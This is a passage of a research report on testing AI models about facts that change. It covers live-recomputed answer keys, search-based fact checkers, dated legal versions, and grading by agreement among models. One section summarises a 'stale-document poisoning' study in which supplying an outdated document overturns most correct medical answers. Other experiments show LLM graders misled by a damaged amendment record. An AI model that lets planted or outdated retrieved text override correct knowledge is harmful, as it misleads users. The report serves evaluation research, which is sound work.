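In LiveSearch, a question about "the latest" value involves three dates that often differ: the day of the test, the last day the program's request covers, and the day the returned value describes. On Monday, September 14, the programs for US stocks requested data only up to Friday, September 11, the last completed trading session. A model that found a live price on Monday would have a newer number but would probably be marked wrong.

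The key gives a stock's volume for the latest session in which somebody traded. For one thinly traded Hong Kong stock, the September 15 and September 16 snapshots therefore both give 50,000 shares, the volume on September 15. Public web pages may show zero volume for a day without trades, and some models answered zero when asked about such a stock. The key's definition is sensible, but a user could reasonably accept either answer. The key also still lists a Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% with an observation date in January, which is correct because the data service had no newer value.

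Wang and colleagues found that models rarely failed because they searched too little. More often, they failed because a public page used a different definition from the one in the question, such as another way of adjusting prices for splits. Choosing the right definition is part of a financial analyst's job, so it is fair to test. But some of the lost points reflect disagreement about what the question means, and the overall score doesn't separate these from points lost to outdated answers.

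### Errors that recomputing doesn't remove

Any wrong price in the data service passes into the recomputed key. Comparing a sample of the values with a second provider's would catch some mistakes, although the two providers may share a source and its errors. Because the service is proprietary, outside researchers need access to it to run the programs themselves, though they can use the saved snapshots without it.

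A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, still grades the answers. It receives the tested model's answer, the reference answer and the name of the matching rule, and decides whether the answer passes. Conflicts between the reference answer and the grader's stored knowledge should matter little, since the grader is unlikely to have learned yesterday's share price in training, but it can still misjudge a rounding difference. Of the 109 reference answers for September 16, 106 are numbers, so ordinary software could apply most of the rules once it had found the final figure in each reply.

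The questions are all in Chinese, and each needs only one request to the data service. They cover shares, funds, indices and economic statistics, but not currencies, commodities or insurance. High scores are therefore limited evidence that a model can handle changing facts in other subjects.

### Recomputing answers outside finance

The same method works for other data that a program can request. *MCP-Universe* (2025), a test of models that use external tools, fetches current flight prices, weather and counts of open software issues when it marks an answer. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) instead runs a reference agent alongside the model being tested. This agent follows a plan that the researchers checked beforehand, and its result becomes the reference answer. This allows tasks with many steps, though a mistake by the reference agent would put a wrong answer in the key.

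In *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks*, Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026) at the software company Adobe store each reference answer as a Python function. The function queries the company's database at the same time as the agent, so both use the same data. If the database's interface changes, the function fails with an error, much as a LiveSearch run does. A language model splits the agent's response and the function's output into separate claims and matches them, so the agent can answer in a paragraph or a table.

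Tamhane and colleagues compared the language model's pass-or-fail verdicts with those of three experts. They report that agreement, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, rose from 0.331 with reference answers written in ordinary language to 0.427 with the functions, a 29% increase. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The improvement is tiny. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the verdicts agreed with the experts on 34 of 53 cases with the functions, 33 with the written answers, and only 17 with no reference answer. The trial is therefore good evidence for having some kind of key, but not for recomputing it. The database was also an artificial copy of customer data, and the agent's task was to choose suitable datasets, so the trial didn't test how well the functions handle real changes.

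As Wang and colleagues argue, their design suits any field with a stable data source that programs can query, but most knowledge isn't stored in such a source. A database can list the current health minister or the official interest rate. It is much less likely to record whether a tenant can end a lease early after a change in the law, or whether a new guideline still recommends a drug for a patient with kidney disease. The relevant texts may be online, but someone or something has to interpret them. Even for simple facts, an entry may be missing or late, as Meem and colleagues warned about Wikidata.

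### Changes that the question doesn't mention

The tests described so far in this section use direct questions about the facts they check. A LiveSearch question contains words such as "latest", and the model's instructions are to rely on what its tools return rather than on memory. In ordinary use, people often ask for something that depends on a recent change without mentioning the change, and they may not know about it.

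Phukan and colleagues measured the difference with pairs of questions about recent deaths and departures from office, which they took from Wikidata. One pair concerns the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on March 5, 2026. The direct question asks whether Hoare is alive. The indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book, and a model fails if it recommends Hoare. This makes an open-ended answer easy to mark, because the key needs only one name that the model shouldn't recommend.

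The table shows accuracy on the questions about deaths for six models, each using its developer's own search tool at a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% |

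The median gap was 27.5 points for deaths and 15 for departures from office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check who holds an office because office-holders change routinely.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers also ran them with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model either didn't search or searched only for other things in at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 23% of the indirect questions about deaths, even at the high reasoning setting. But when it searched at least twice, it got 78% right, close to the other models.

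Direct tests can therefore overstate how reliably a model will notice a change on its own. But the gap is probably smaller than 27.5 points in ordinary use, because Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three of its replies without search. This selected the cases where the model's outdated knowledge was most likely to mislead it. More reasoning also helped some models a great deal. GPT-5.4's score on the indirect questions about deaths rose from 57.5% at the low reasoning setting to 92.0% at the high one.

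## Checking an answer against current sources

When no database holds the answer, a tester can search for documents that confirm or contradict what the model said. This needs no answer key, and the evidence can be as recent as the day of the check. But documents go out of date, so the tester also has to work out which ones applied on the reference date.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Niwa and colleagues include the question "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?" One model answered that there is normally a fee and that the number is 119. A checker splits this answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false. For each claim, it writes a search query, fetches pages and sends the relevant passages to a grader, which decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. According to one page, ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing,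 which contradicts the claim about the fee.

The usual score is the share of claims that turn out to be correct. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of models that search the web and write reports, calculates it this way:

factuality = correct claims / all extracted claims

The score ignores anything the answer leaves out, so a short and cautious answer can do very well.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove a date. Suppose an answer gives the 2019 price of a bus pass, but the extracted claim omits the year. The checker will then compare the old price with today's and mark a correct statement as wrong. Niwa and colleagues had a language model restore missing dates, names and other context before the search began.

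The best-known early checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how it extracts claims, rewrites those with vague references and drops those it considers irrelevant. The paper also cites an objection that the last step discards many checkable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors, including VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact, which reduces the number of searches by first settling the claims that the model is confident about.

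*EAVer* (2026) uses the same shortcut. Its prompt tells the model to search only when a group of related claims includes one of medium or low confidence. This is reasonable for stable facts but risky for changing ones, because a model can be highly confident of something that was true when its training data ended. A checker with a 2025 cutoff might approve the claim that Anne Hidalgo is mayor of Paris without searching at all. (This is an inference from how graders behave when they work from stored knowledge, not a measured result.)

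Other recent checkers search and read more. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads whole documents instead of search snippets, asks follow-up questions about each document and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. On claims from long research reports, its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's. The comparison uses the team's own test, whose labels can change when a checker successfully challenges them, so the gap may be smaller on other tests.

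### What "not enough information" can mean

A checker may be unable to decide because there is no evidence, because the search missed it, or because the grader failed to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by tracking the evidence through each step. They checked 293 claims with a small open model, first using collections that held only the passages human annotators had relied on.

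One search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly true or false, although the grader had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The grader gave no definite verdict on 15 of those 33. It gave a definite verdict on each of the other 18, but the program's validation rules overturned it.

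One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence that contradicted it, and the grader correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", an error that better searching would not have prevented.

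When the same system searched the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search procedures didn't recover the loss, though a larger model might do better. Tests with hand-picked evidence evidently make checking look easier than it is.

The evidence in such tests can also be old. *CAAFC* (2026) compared the stored evidence in two fact-checking collections with what a Google search now returns. In every case where the dates didn't match, at least two of three language models preferred the new evidence. The researchers had selected these cases for that mismatch, so the result doesn't show how common old evidence is.

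### Three questions about a source

Suppose a tenant in Germany emails the landlord on February 20, 2025, to object to a notice of termination, and a model claims that the objection is invalid because the law requires a signed letter. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required one until January 1, 2025, when the law changed to allow an email.

A checker might find any of three sources for this claim, of which the second is hypothetical.

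| Source | Does it contain the claim? | Is it accurate for its time? | Does it apply on February 20, 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of section 574b from 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page that misreports the 2025 rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text of section 574b from 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

A checker that tests only whether a source contains a claim will accept the claim even if the source is outdated or mistaken. Huang and colleagues criticize tests that check only whether a report's claims match its citations for this reason. DailyReport measures agreement with the cited page separately from correctness, which shows when a claim matches its citation but is wrong.

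The newest source can be the wrong one to check an answer against. If a German police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking an available judge, the order was unlawful, because the exception for such traffic offenses took effect only on August 24, 2017. A checker that used the current law would wrongly reject the answer that the order was unlawful.

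More formally, let s be the date on which a document takes effect and e the date on which it stops applying. The document is in force on the reference date t if

s ≤ t < e

A document often gives the start date but usually not the end date, because nobody knew it at the time of writing. A checker has to find the end date in a later document or in an amendment record, which lists what replaced each document and when.

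### Testing whether graders notice a replaced document

Amendment records are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel tested what happens when a gap in the record makes an outdated document look current. They used 48 cases in which one of the internet's technical standards, known as RFCs (Requests for Comments), replaced another, because the publisher's index records these replacements. For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, a standard for sending email.

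Each question asks which document specifies a topic as of a certain date, and each answer cites one document. The researchers wrote four items for each replacement.

| Item | Document the answer cites | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document | After its replacement | Reject, because another document replaced it |
| Control | The new document | After the replacement | Accept |
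| Date control | The old document | Before the new one existed | Accept |
| Decoy | A document from another pair, which a newer one updated but didn't replace | After the update | Accept |

A grader that rejects every old document will fail the date controls, and one that rejects any document when a newer one covers the same subject will fail the decoys. The date controls proved useful in a pilot study, where Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of 48 date controls as outdated or not yet published.

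The graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, minus any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. A fault counted as caught only if the grader named the cited document and gave its replacement as the reason. This rule also kept irrelevant objections from counting as false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date.

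When given a correct line from the amendment record, each of the four graders caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looked up the record would have caught all of them, so this result is weak evidence of the graders' ability.

Shah and colleagues then randomly removed half the links from the record, which left it listing 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each grader caught without the record and with the damaged record presented in four different ways.

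| Grader | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four graders did better with no record than with the damaged one. Gemini and GPT-5.5 raised no objection to any of the faults they missed. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but hardly helped, so the problem isn't just that the graders believed a false statement.

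Trusting the record was not unreasonable, since the prompt presented the line as an official lookup and didn't mention any gaps. Labeling the line as unverified or adding the warning helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regain most or all of the catches they had lost compared with using the texts alone. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant, because it had lost only eight catches. But the false alarms also returned, and this table shows how many of the 48 decoys each grader wrongly flagged.

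| Grader | Texts alone | "In force" | Labeled an unverified note | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the graders switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing one against the other. The results fit that conclusion, but a grader that can't treat the record as complete has to check the texts to recognize a correct "in force" answer. Some of the false alarms are also debatable. For example, all four graders flagged RFC 6810, which is formally still in force, although a newer document specifies a later version of the same protocol.

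Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how many gaps the record has. For GPT-5.5, the warning raised the catch rate on missing links by 58 points and the false-alarm rate on decoys by 17 points. It would add more false alarms than catches if answers like the decoys outnumbered the faults missing from the record by more than 3.5 to 1. That could easily happen with a nearly complete record. However, a missed fault may do more harm than a false alarm.

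In another experiment, the graders could also report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had apparently detected many of the conflicts that it hadn't reported before. GPT-5.5 used this option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never. A tester can add the option with almost no extra work, but it evidently won't help with every grader.

Catches dropped again when the researchers removed a different random half of the links. Gemini's fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The two halves had 12 links in common, so this was only partly a new test. In the pilot, Claude had lost just one of 11 catches, which suggests that sets this small can't reliably rank graders.

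The results may also overstate how well graders would do with other kinds of documents. A new RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract. Of the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, Claude caught 7 from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract, so a grader could easily miss the connection.

### When a search returns an outdated page

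The graders in that test could compare the old document with the new one, but a search may return only the old one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* measured how this affects models that write answers. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They first asked each question without a document, then repeated it with one authentic but outdated document. Their measure counts only the questions that the model had got right at first:

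poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong / answers correct without the document

The GPT-5.5 result in medicine mentioned earlier (74 of 83) is a rate of 89%. The rate was much lower in the other fields, at 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples outside medicine are small, but 89% is clearly not a general estimate of the damage from an outdated page.

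The instructions strongly affected the two small models that the researchers studied most closely. With a neutral heading and no instruction, the outdated document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. With an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The researchers don't break down the GPT-5.5 results by instruction, so that model's rate might also be lower with neutral wording.

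Graders that read an outdated page probably face the same risk, and a misled grader would make the same errors as a test with an outdated answer key. The risk to graders is an inference, because Ahmed and colleagues tested models that write answers, not models that grade them. But testers often tell graders to judge only by the evidence supplied, and a similar instruction made the answering models more vulnerable. In the pilot for the RFC test, Claude's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate on date controls was 71 points with both texts and 25 with the cited document alone.

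It helps to tell a model when a document stopped applying. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the change and one after. The models should have followed the document only for the earlier date. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also included a sentence saying when the document had stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. Still, a publication date alone does little to prevent outdated answers, and the end date has to come from a reliable record.

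Search engines don't reliably filter out old pages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, tested this with a simulated search engine that held both current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included the current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the ranking favored recent documents, outdated ones appeared for 50% of questions, but the current document also appeared less often, for 70%.

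Even when a model has the current passage, an outdated one can lead it to a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly when it received the current passage and an irrelevant one. When an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one, it answered 83% correctly, and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 10%, even though the prompt included the modification dates and an instruction to prefer recent information. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the newest passage first, while Qwen2.5 7B did better with the oldest first.

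The simulation is harder than searching the live web in one respect, because the old and new versions of a Wikipedia article are almost identical. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that real outdated pages are more varied. Some may be easier to recognize as outdated, but others won't have a reliable date.

### Right outcomes with the wrong law

A check that covers only the final answer can miss an outdated source. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested two models on 312 questions about German statutes, including the ones about the tenant's email and the blood sample. The answers to 115 of the questions depend on amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024, the cutoff the researchers set for both models. Legal experts approved every question in the set and rejected candidates for which the old and new versions of the law led to the same result.

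A grader with the reference answer separately scored the outcome, the legal reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks on three of these. In "version-filtered search", the system extracted the date of the events from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version |
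|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no search | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, version-filtered search | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no search | 24% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, version-filtered search | 87% | 51% | 70% |

Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right, but none of its answers received full marks for legal reasoning. Many received partial marks, and the average reasoning score was about 0.2 out of 1. Prior and colleagues point out that many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that applied the old law perfectly should get nearly all of them wrong. Many of the correct outcomes were therefore probably guesses or the result of two errors that canceled out.

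Checking only the outcome would have given these answers undeserved credit. A lawyer who relied on one would be citing a superseded rule, even if the conclusion happened to be right. The tester therefore needs to record which version of the provision each answer applies and compare it with the version in force on the date of the events.

Web search helped less than the filter, especially for ChatGPT-5.1. On a separate set of questions about events governed by older law, models with web search also scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that searches tend to return the current version of a law even when the question is about an earlier period.

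The filter works so well partly because these questions give the date of the events and the researchers had a database of dated versions. The grader is also less dependable on some criteria than on others. Its agreement with a legal expert was κ = 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for the provisions cited. A version check therefore needs some human review.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules from 1969 to 2025. If the reference answer contains a single date and the model's answer gets it wrong, the answer scores zero, however good the rest of it is. This strict scoring prevents a correct description of the wrong version of the rules from earning partial credit.

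Nine models answered these questions with the relevant official documents in the prompt. The best score was 88% when the answer depended on a single document, but 75% when the model had to choose among several versions by date. In the hardest task, the prompt also included a misleading statement of the wrong version, and no model scored above 28%. Providing the right text is evidently not enough if a user or another document confidently contradicts it.

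### Labels with a reference date

JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese test from Niwa and colleagues, avoids the problem of undated labels by giving every label a reference date. A claim such as "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is labeled supported, contradicted or undecided as of that date, and the checker can receive the date along with the claim. Unless the claim specifies another time, the reference date is the day the researchers collected the evidence. The reference date for the ambulance claim is February 15, 2026.

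The researchers also chose in advance which sources could count, listing 1,397 web domains that included government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites that might already have published a verdict. All annotators saw the same pages for each claim and recorded the passage they based their decision on. Only two of the 1,913 claims had no page from an approved domain, so claims were mostly labelled undecided because the available pages didn't settle them. The list doesn't ensure that a page is still current, so an outdated page on a ministry's website would qualify.

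Niwa and colleagues used these records to test reading and source selection separately. They scored models with macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, with 1 as a perfect score. Given only the deciding passage, six models scored 0.69 to 0.77. When they had to find the evidence among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored 0.46 to 0.71. Scores fell least for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the difference between these models would therefore not show up in a test that supplies the right passage.

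The surrounding answer can also mislead a checker. The four small open models were much more likely to accept a claim when they were given the full answer it came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though it was prompted to judge only the claim. The two commercial models changed far less.

Adding the reference date to the prompt changed scores only slightly, by at most 0.063, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the six models. This is a weak test of whether models can use dates, because the pages came from searches made on the reference date. A harder test would include pages from after that date, or ask about a much earlier one.

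Niwa and colleagues warn that the labels may become outdated and will need periodic updates. A dated label remains correct for its date, but a checker that searches the live web in 2027 will find later pages and may correctly reach a different verdict. To reuse the old labels fairly, a tester would have to limit the search to pages from before the reference date. That may require web archives, since the released data contain links and quoted passages but not the full pages.

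## Agreement between answers as a substitute for a key

Searching for evidence takes time, and a current page may be hard to find. Some methods instead compare only the answers, either from one model asked several times or from several models asked once each, and treat agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. This takes little effort and works for almost any question, but models trained before a change can all agree on the old answer.

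### Asking one model several times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. A model that invents a detail will often invent a different one next time, but it should repeat something it learned well. SelfCheckGPT, an early method based on this idea from 2023, collects several replies to a prompt and checks whether the others support each sentence of the first reply.

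Semantic entropy, from the same period, first groups the replies by meaning, so that "Anne Hidalgo" and "The mayor is Hidalgo" count as one answer. In the version tested in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), two replies belong together if a small language model finds that each implies the other. If q_c is the share of replies in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ q_c · log₂ q_c

The entropy of five replies ranges from 0 bits when they all mean the same thing to 2.32 bits when they all differ in meaning, according to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026). If three replies name one mayor and two name another, the entropy is 0.97 bits.

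Checking agreement between answers works well for errors that vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected 16 replies per question from four open models and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that changed between replies. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

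The low scores are almost inevitable, because the researchers defined a repeated error as one where every reply had the same meaning, and semantic entropy is zero in that case. Their count of these errors is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between replies, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's mistakes.

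Other tests had similar results. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold*. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which 53 students each sampled 50 replies per question. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Telling it to reason first reduced its error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but repetition still doesn't confirm that an answer is correct.

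### Outdated answers that don't vary

The facts in those tests are stable. But a model with outdated information can name Hidalgo as mayor of Paris five times out of five, which gives a semantic entropy of zero, the same score as a model that correctly names her successor every time.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are more uncertain about facts that have changed since their cutoff than about facts that haven't. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners from Wikidata, along with each holder's dates, and asked six open models about them. They counted a fact as changed if its holder at the model's cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026. The comparison used only questions about years after the cutoff.

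Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, and the other methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A forecast made without the model, using the decay formula from earlier in this report and each fact's past rate of change, reached 0.71 on the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff.

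Uncertainty still helps somewhat in choosing which answers to check. In a simulation that looked up a fifth of the answers, ranking them by entropy found 45% of the outdated ones, compared with about 20% for a random choice. Ranking by past rate of change found 49%. A small classifier that read the model's internal state did best, at 63%, but it needs a set of dated answers to learn from, so it can't replace a key altogether. The six models have at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024, and larger ones may behave differently.

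Pletenev and colleagues ran a related test on 400 questions, half with stable answers and half with changeable ones. Two measures of uncertainty, based on the probabilities a model assigns to its words, correlated only mildly with whether the answer could change.

### Changing the date in the question

A tester can also ask the same question for several dates and compare the answers. If they differ, the model has stored more than one answer, and the date determines which one it gives. This can reveal a newer stored answer that the model doesn't give by default, as happened with Vietnam's provinces.

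The answers may stay the same because the fact was stable throughout, because the model ignores the date, or because it doesn't know about the change. In one of Elbadry and colleagues' examples, Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023. Wolf is the right answer for 2022, so a model that names him for both years is consistent but wrong about 2024.

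There is good evidence that the year in a prompt can influence a model's answer. Elbadry and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and had different correct answers. They copied part of a model's internal state from one run into the other. At the most effective position, this restored 86% to 106% of the first answer's advantage over the second, depending on the model. But they used only prompts that the model had answered correctly for the first year, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models' answers generally fit the date.

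A model's answer can also change when the fact has not. When questions about Vietnam mentioned a recent date, some models also changed their answers about communes that the reform had left alone. The method detects sensitivity to dates, and it has nothing to compare for anything after the cutoff.

### How often models share a mistake

Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

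probability that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same 4% when their errors are independent, 10.4% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.4, and 20% when ρ is 1. Claims that became false after both models' training cutoffs should push ρ towards 1, because both models learned the old fact.

People often choose a second model from a different developer to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using simple classifiers to extract each model's judgment from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When facts change,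 choosing a second model with a later training cutoff should help more than choosing one from a different developer.

They also found a way to prove some shared errors without a key. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It wouldn't catch a typical outdated belief, because a model that accepts "Hidalgo is mayor" and rejects "Hidalgo is not mayor" doesn't contradict itself.

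*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers on a much larger scale. Among 71 models on a public leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer.

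Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Less accurate models scored too high, and more accurate models scored too low because their correct answers got no credit where the key was wrong. If the key came from an outdated model, a newer model would score too low for the same reason.

A second model can catch many of the first model's mistakes about stable facts, particularly if it is larger. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error in every reply to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of those questions.

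### Votes and weighted rankings

Several models can also vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information such a vote contains. Nine graders from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k graders have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth

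effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more graders of this kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they agreed. More sophisticated methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent graders.

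Other tasks show similar losses. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. It isn't clear how many of the errors came from outdated law.

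One response is to give better graders more weight. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system in which models write questions, answer them and grade one another. The system weights each grader by how well it agrees with the rest of the panel, and each question by how much the models' scores on it differ, since a question that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them.

The main result is a correlation of 0.86 between the system's accuracy scores and objective correctness on 191 science questions. The questions came from existing public sets, so the result concerns facts that don't change. All three graders gave identical verdicts, and each alone had the same correlation. This is evidence that these graders could recognize correct answers to science questions, but it doesn't show that voting helped. On summaries, where quality is harder to define, the panel's correlation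 with a reference measure was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for a single GPT-4o grader.

The weights protect against some bad graders. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six graders that scored at random to a panel of four, the weighted results barely changed. But when they put five graders with a shared error on a panel with four good ones, the five became the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

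Outdated knowledge is a natural example of an error that graders share. If most of the panel has an old cutoff, the system will reduce the weight of a grader that knows about a recent change. The question weights would make this worse, because a question counts more when the models' scores on it differ. A changed fact that only the newest model knows would therefore count heavily against that model, while one that every model gets wrong would have little influence.

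Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the graders' weights and the models' quality together. Graders see answers from two models and choose the better one. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores and γₖ is the weight of grader k, then

probability that grader k prefers model i to model j = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

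In one experiment, the most sensitive grader had a γ of 3.5 and the least sensitive had 0.05. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, the most sensitive grader would pick the better model about 85% of the time, and the least sensitive would pick it 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, this method's ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all graders counted equally. That is a close match, but the human ranking reflects which answers people prefer, and people who don't know that a fact has changed may prefer the old answer too.

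Xu and colleagues point out that a grader's weight, γ, measures how sharply the grader separates models along the ranking the method has estimated, not correctness. The method also assumes that graders' errors are independent once quality and weights are known, and the researchers leave shared errors to future work. Because γ can't be negative, an up-to-date grader that consistently prefers current answers should end up with a weight near zero if the estimated ranking favors outdated models.

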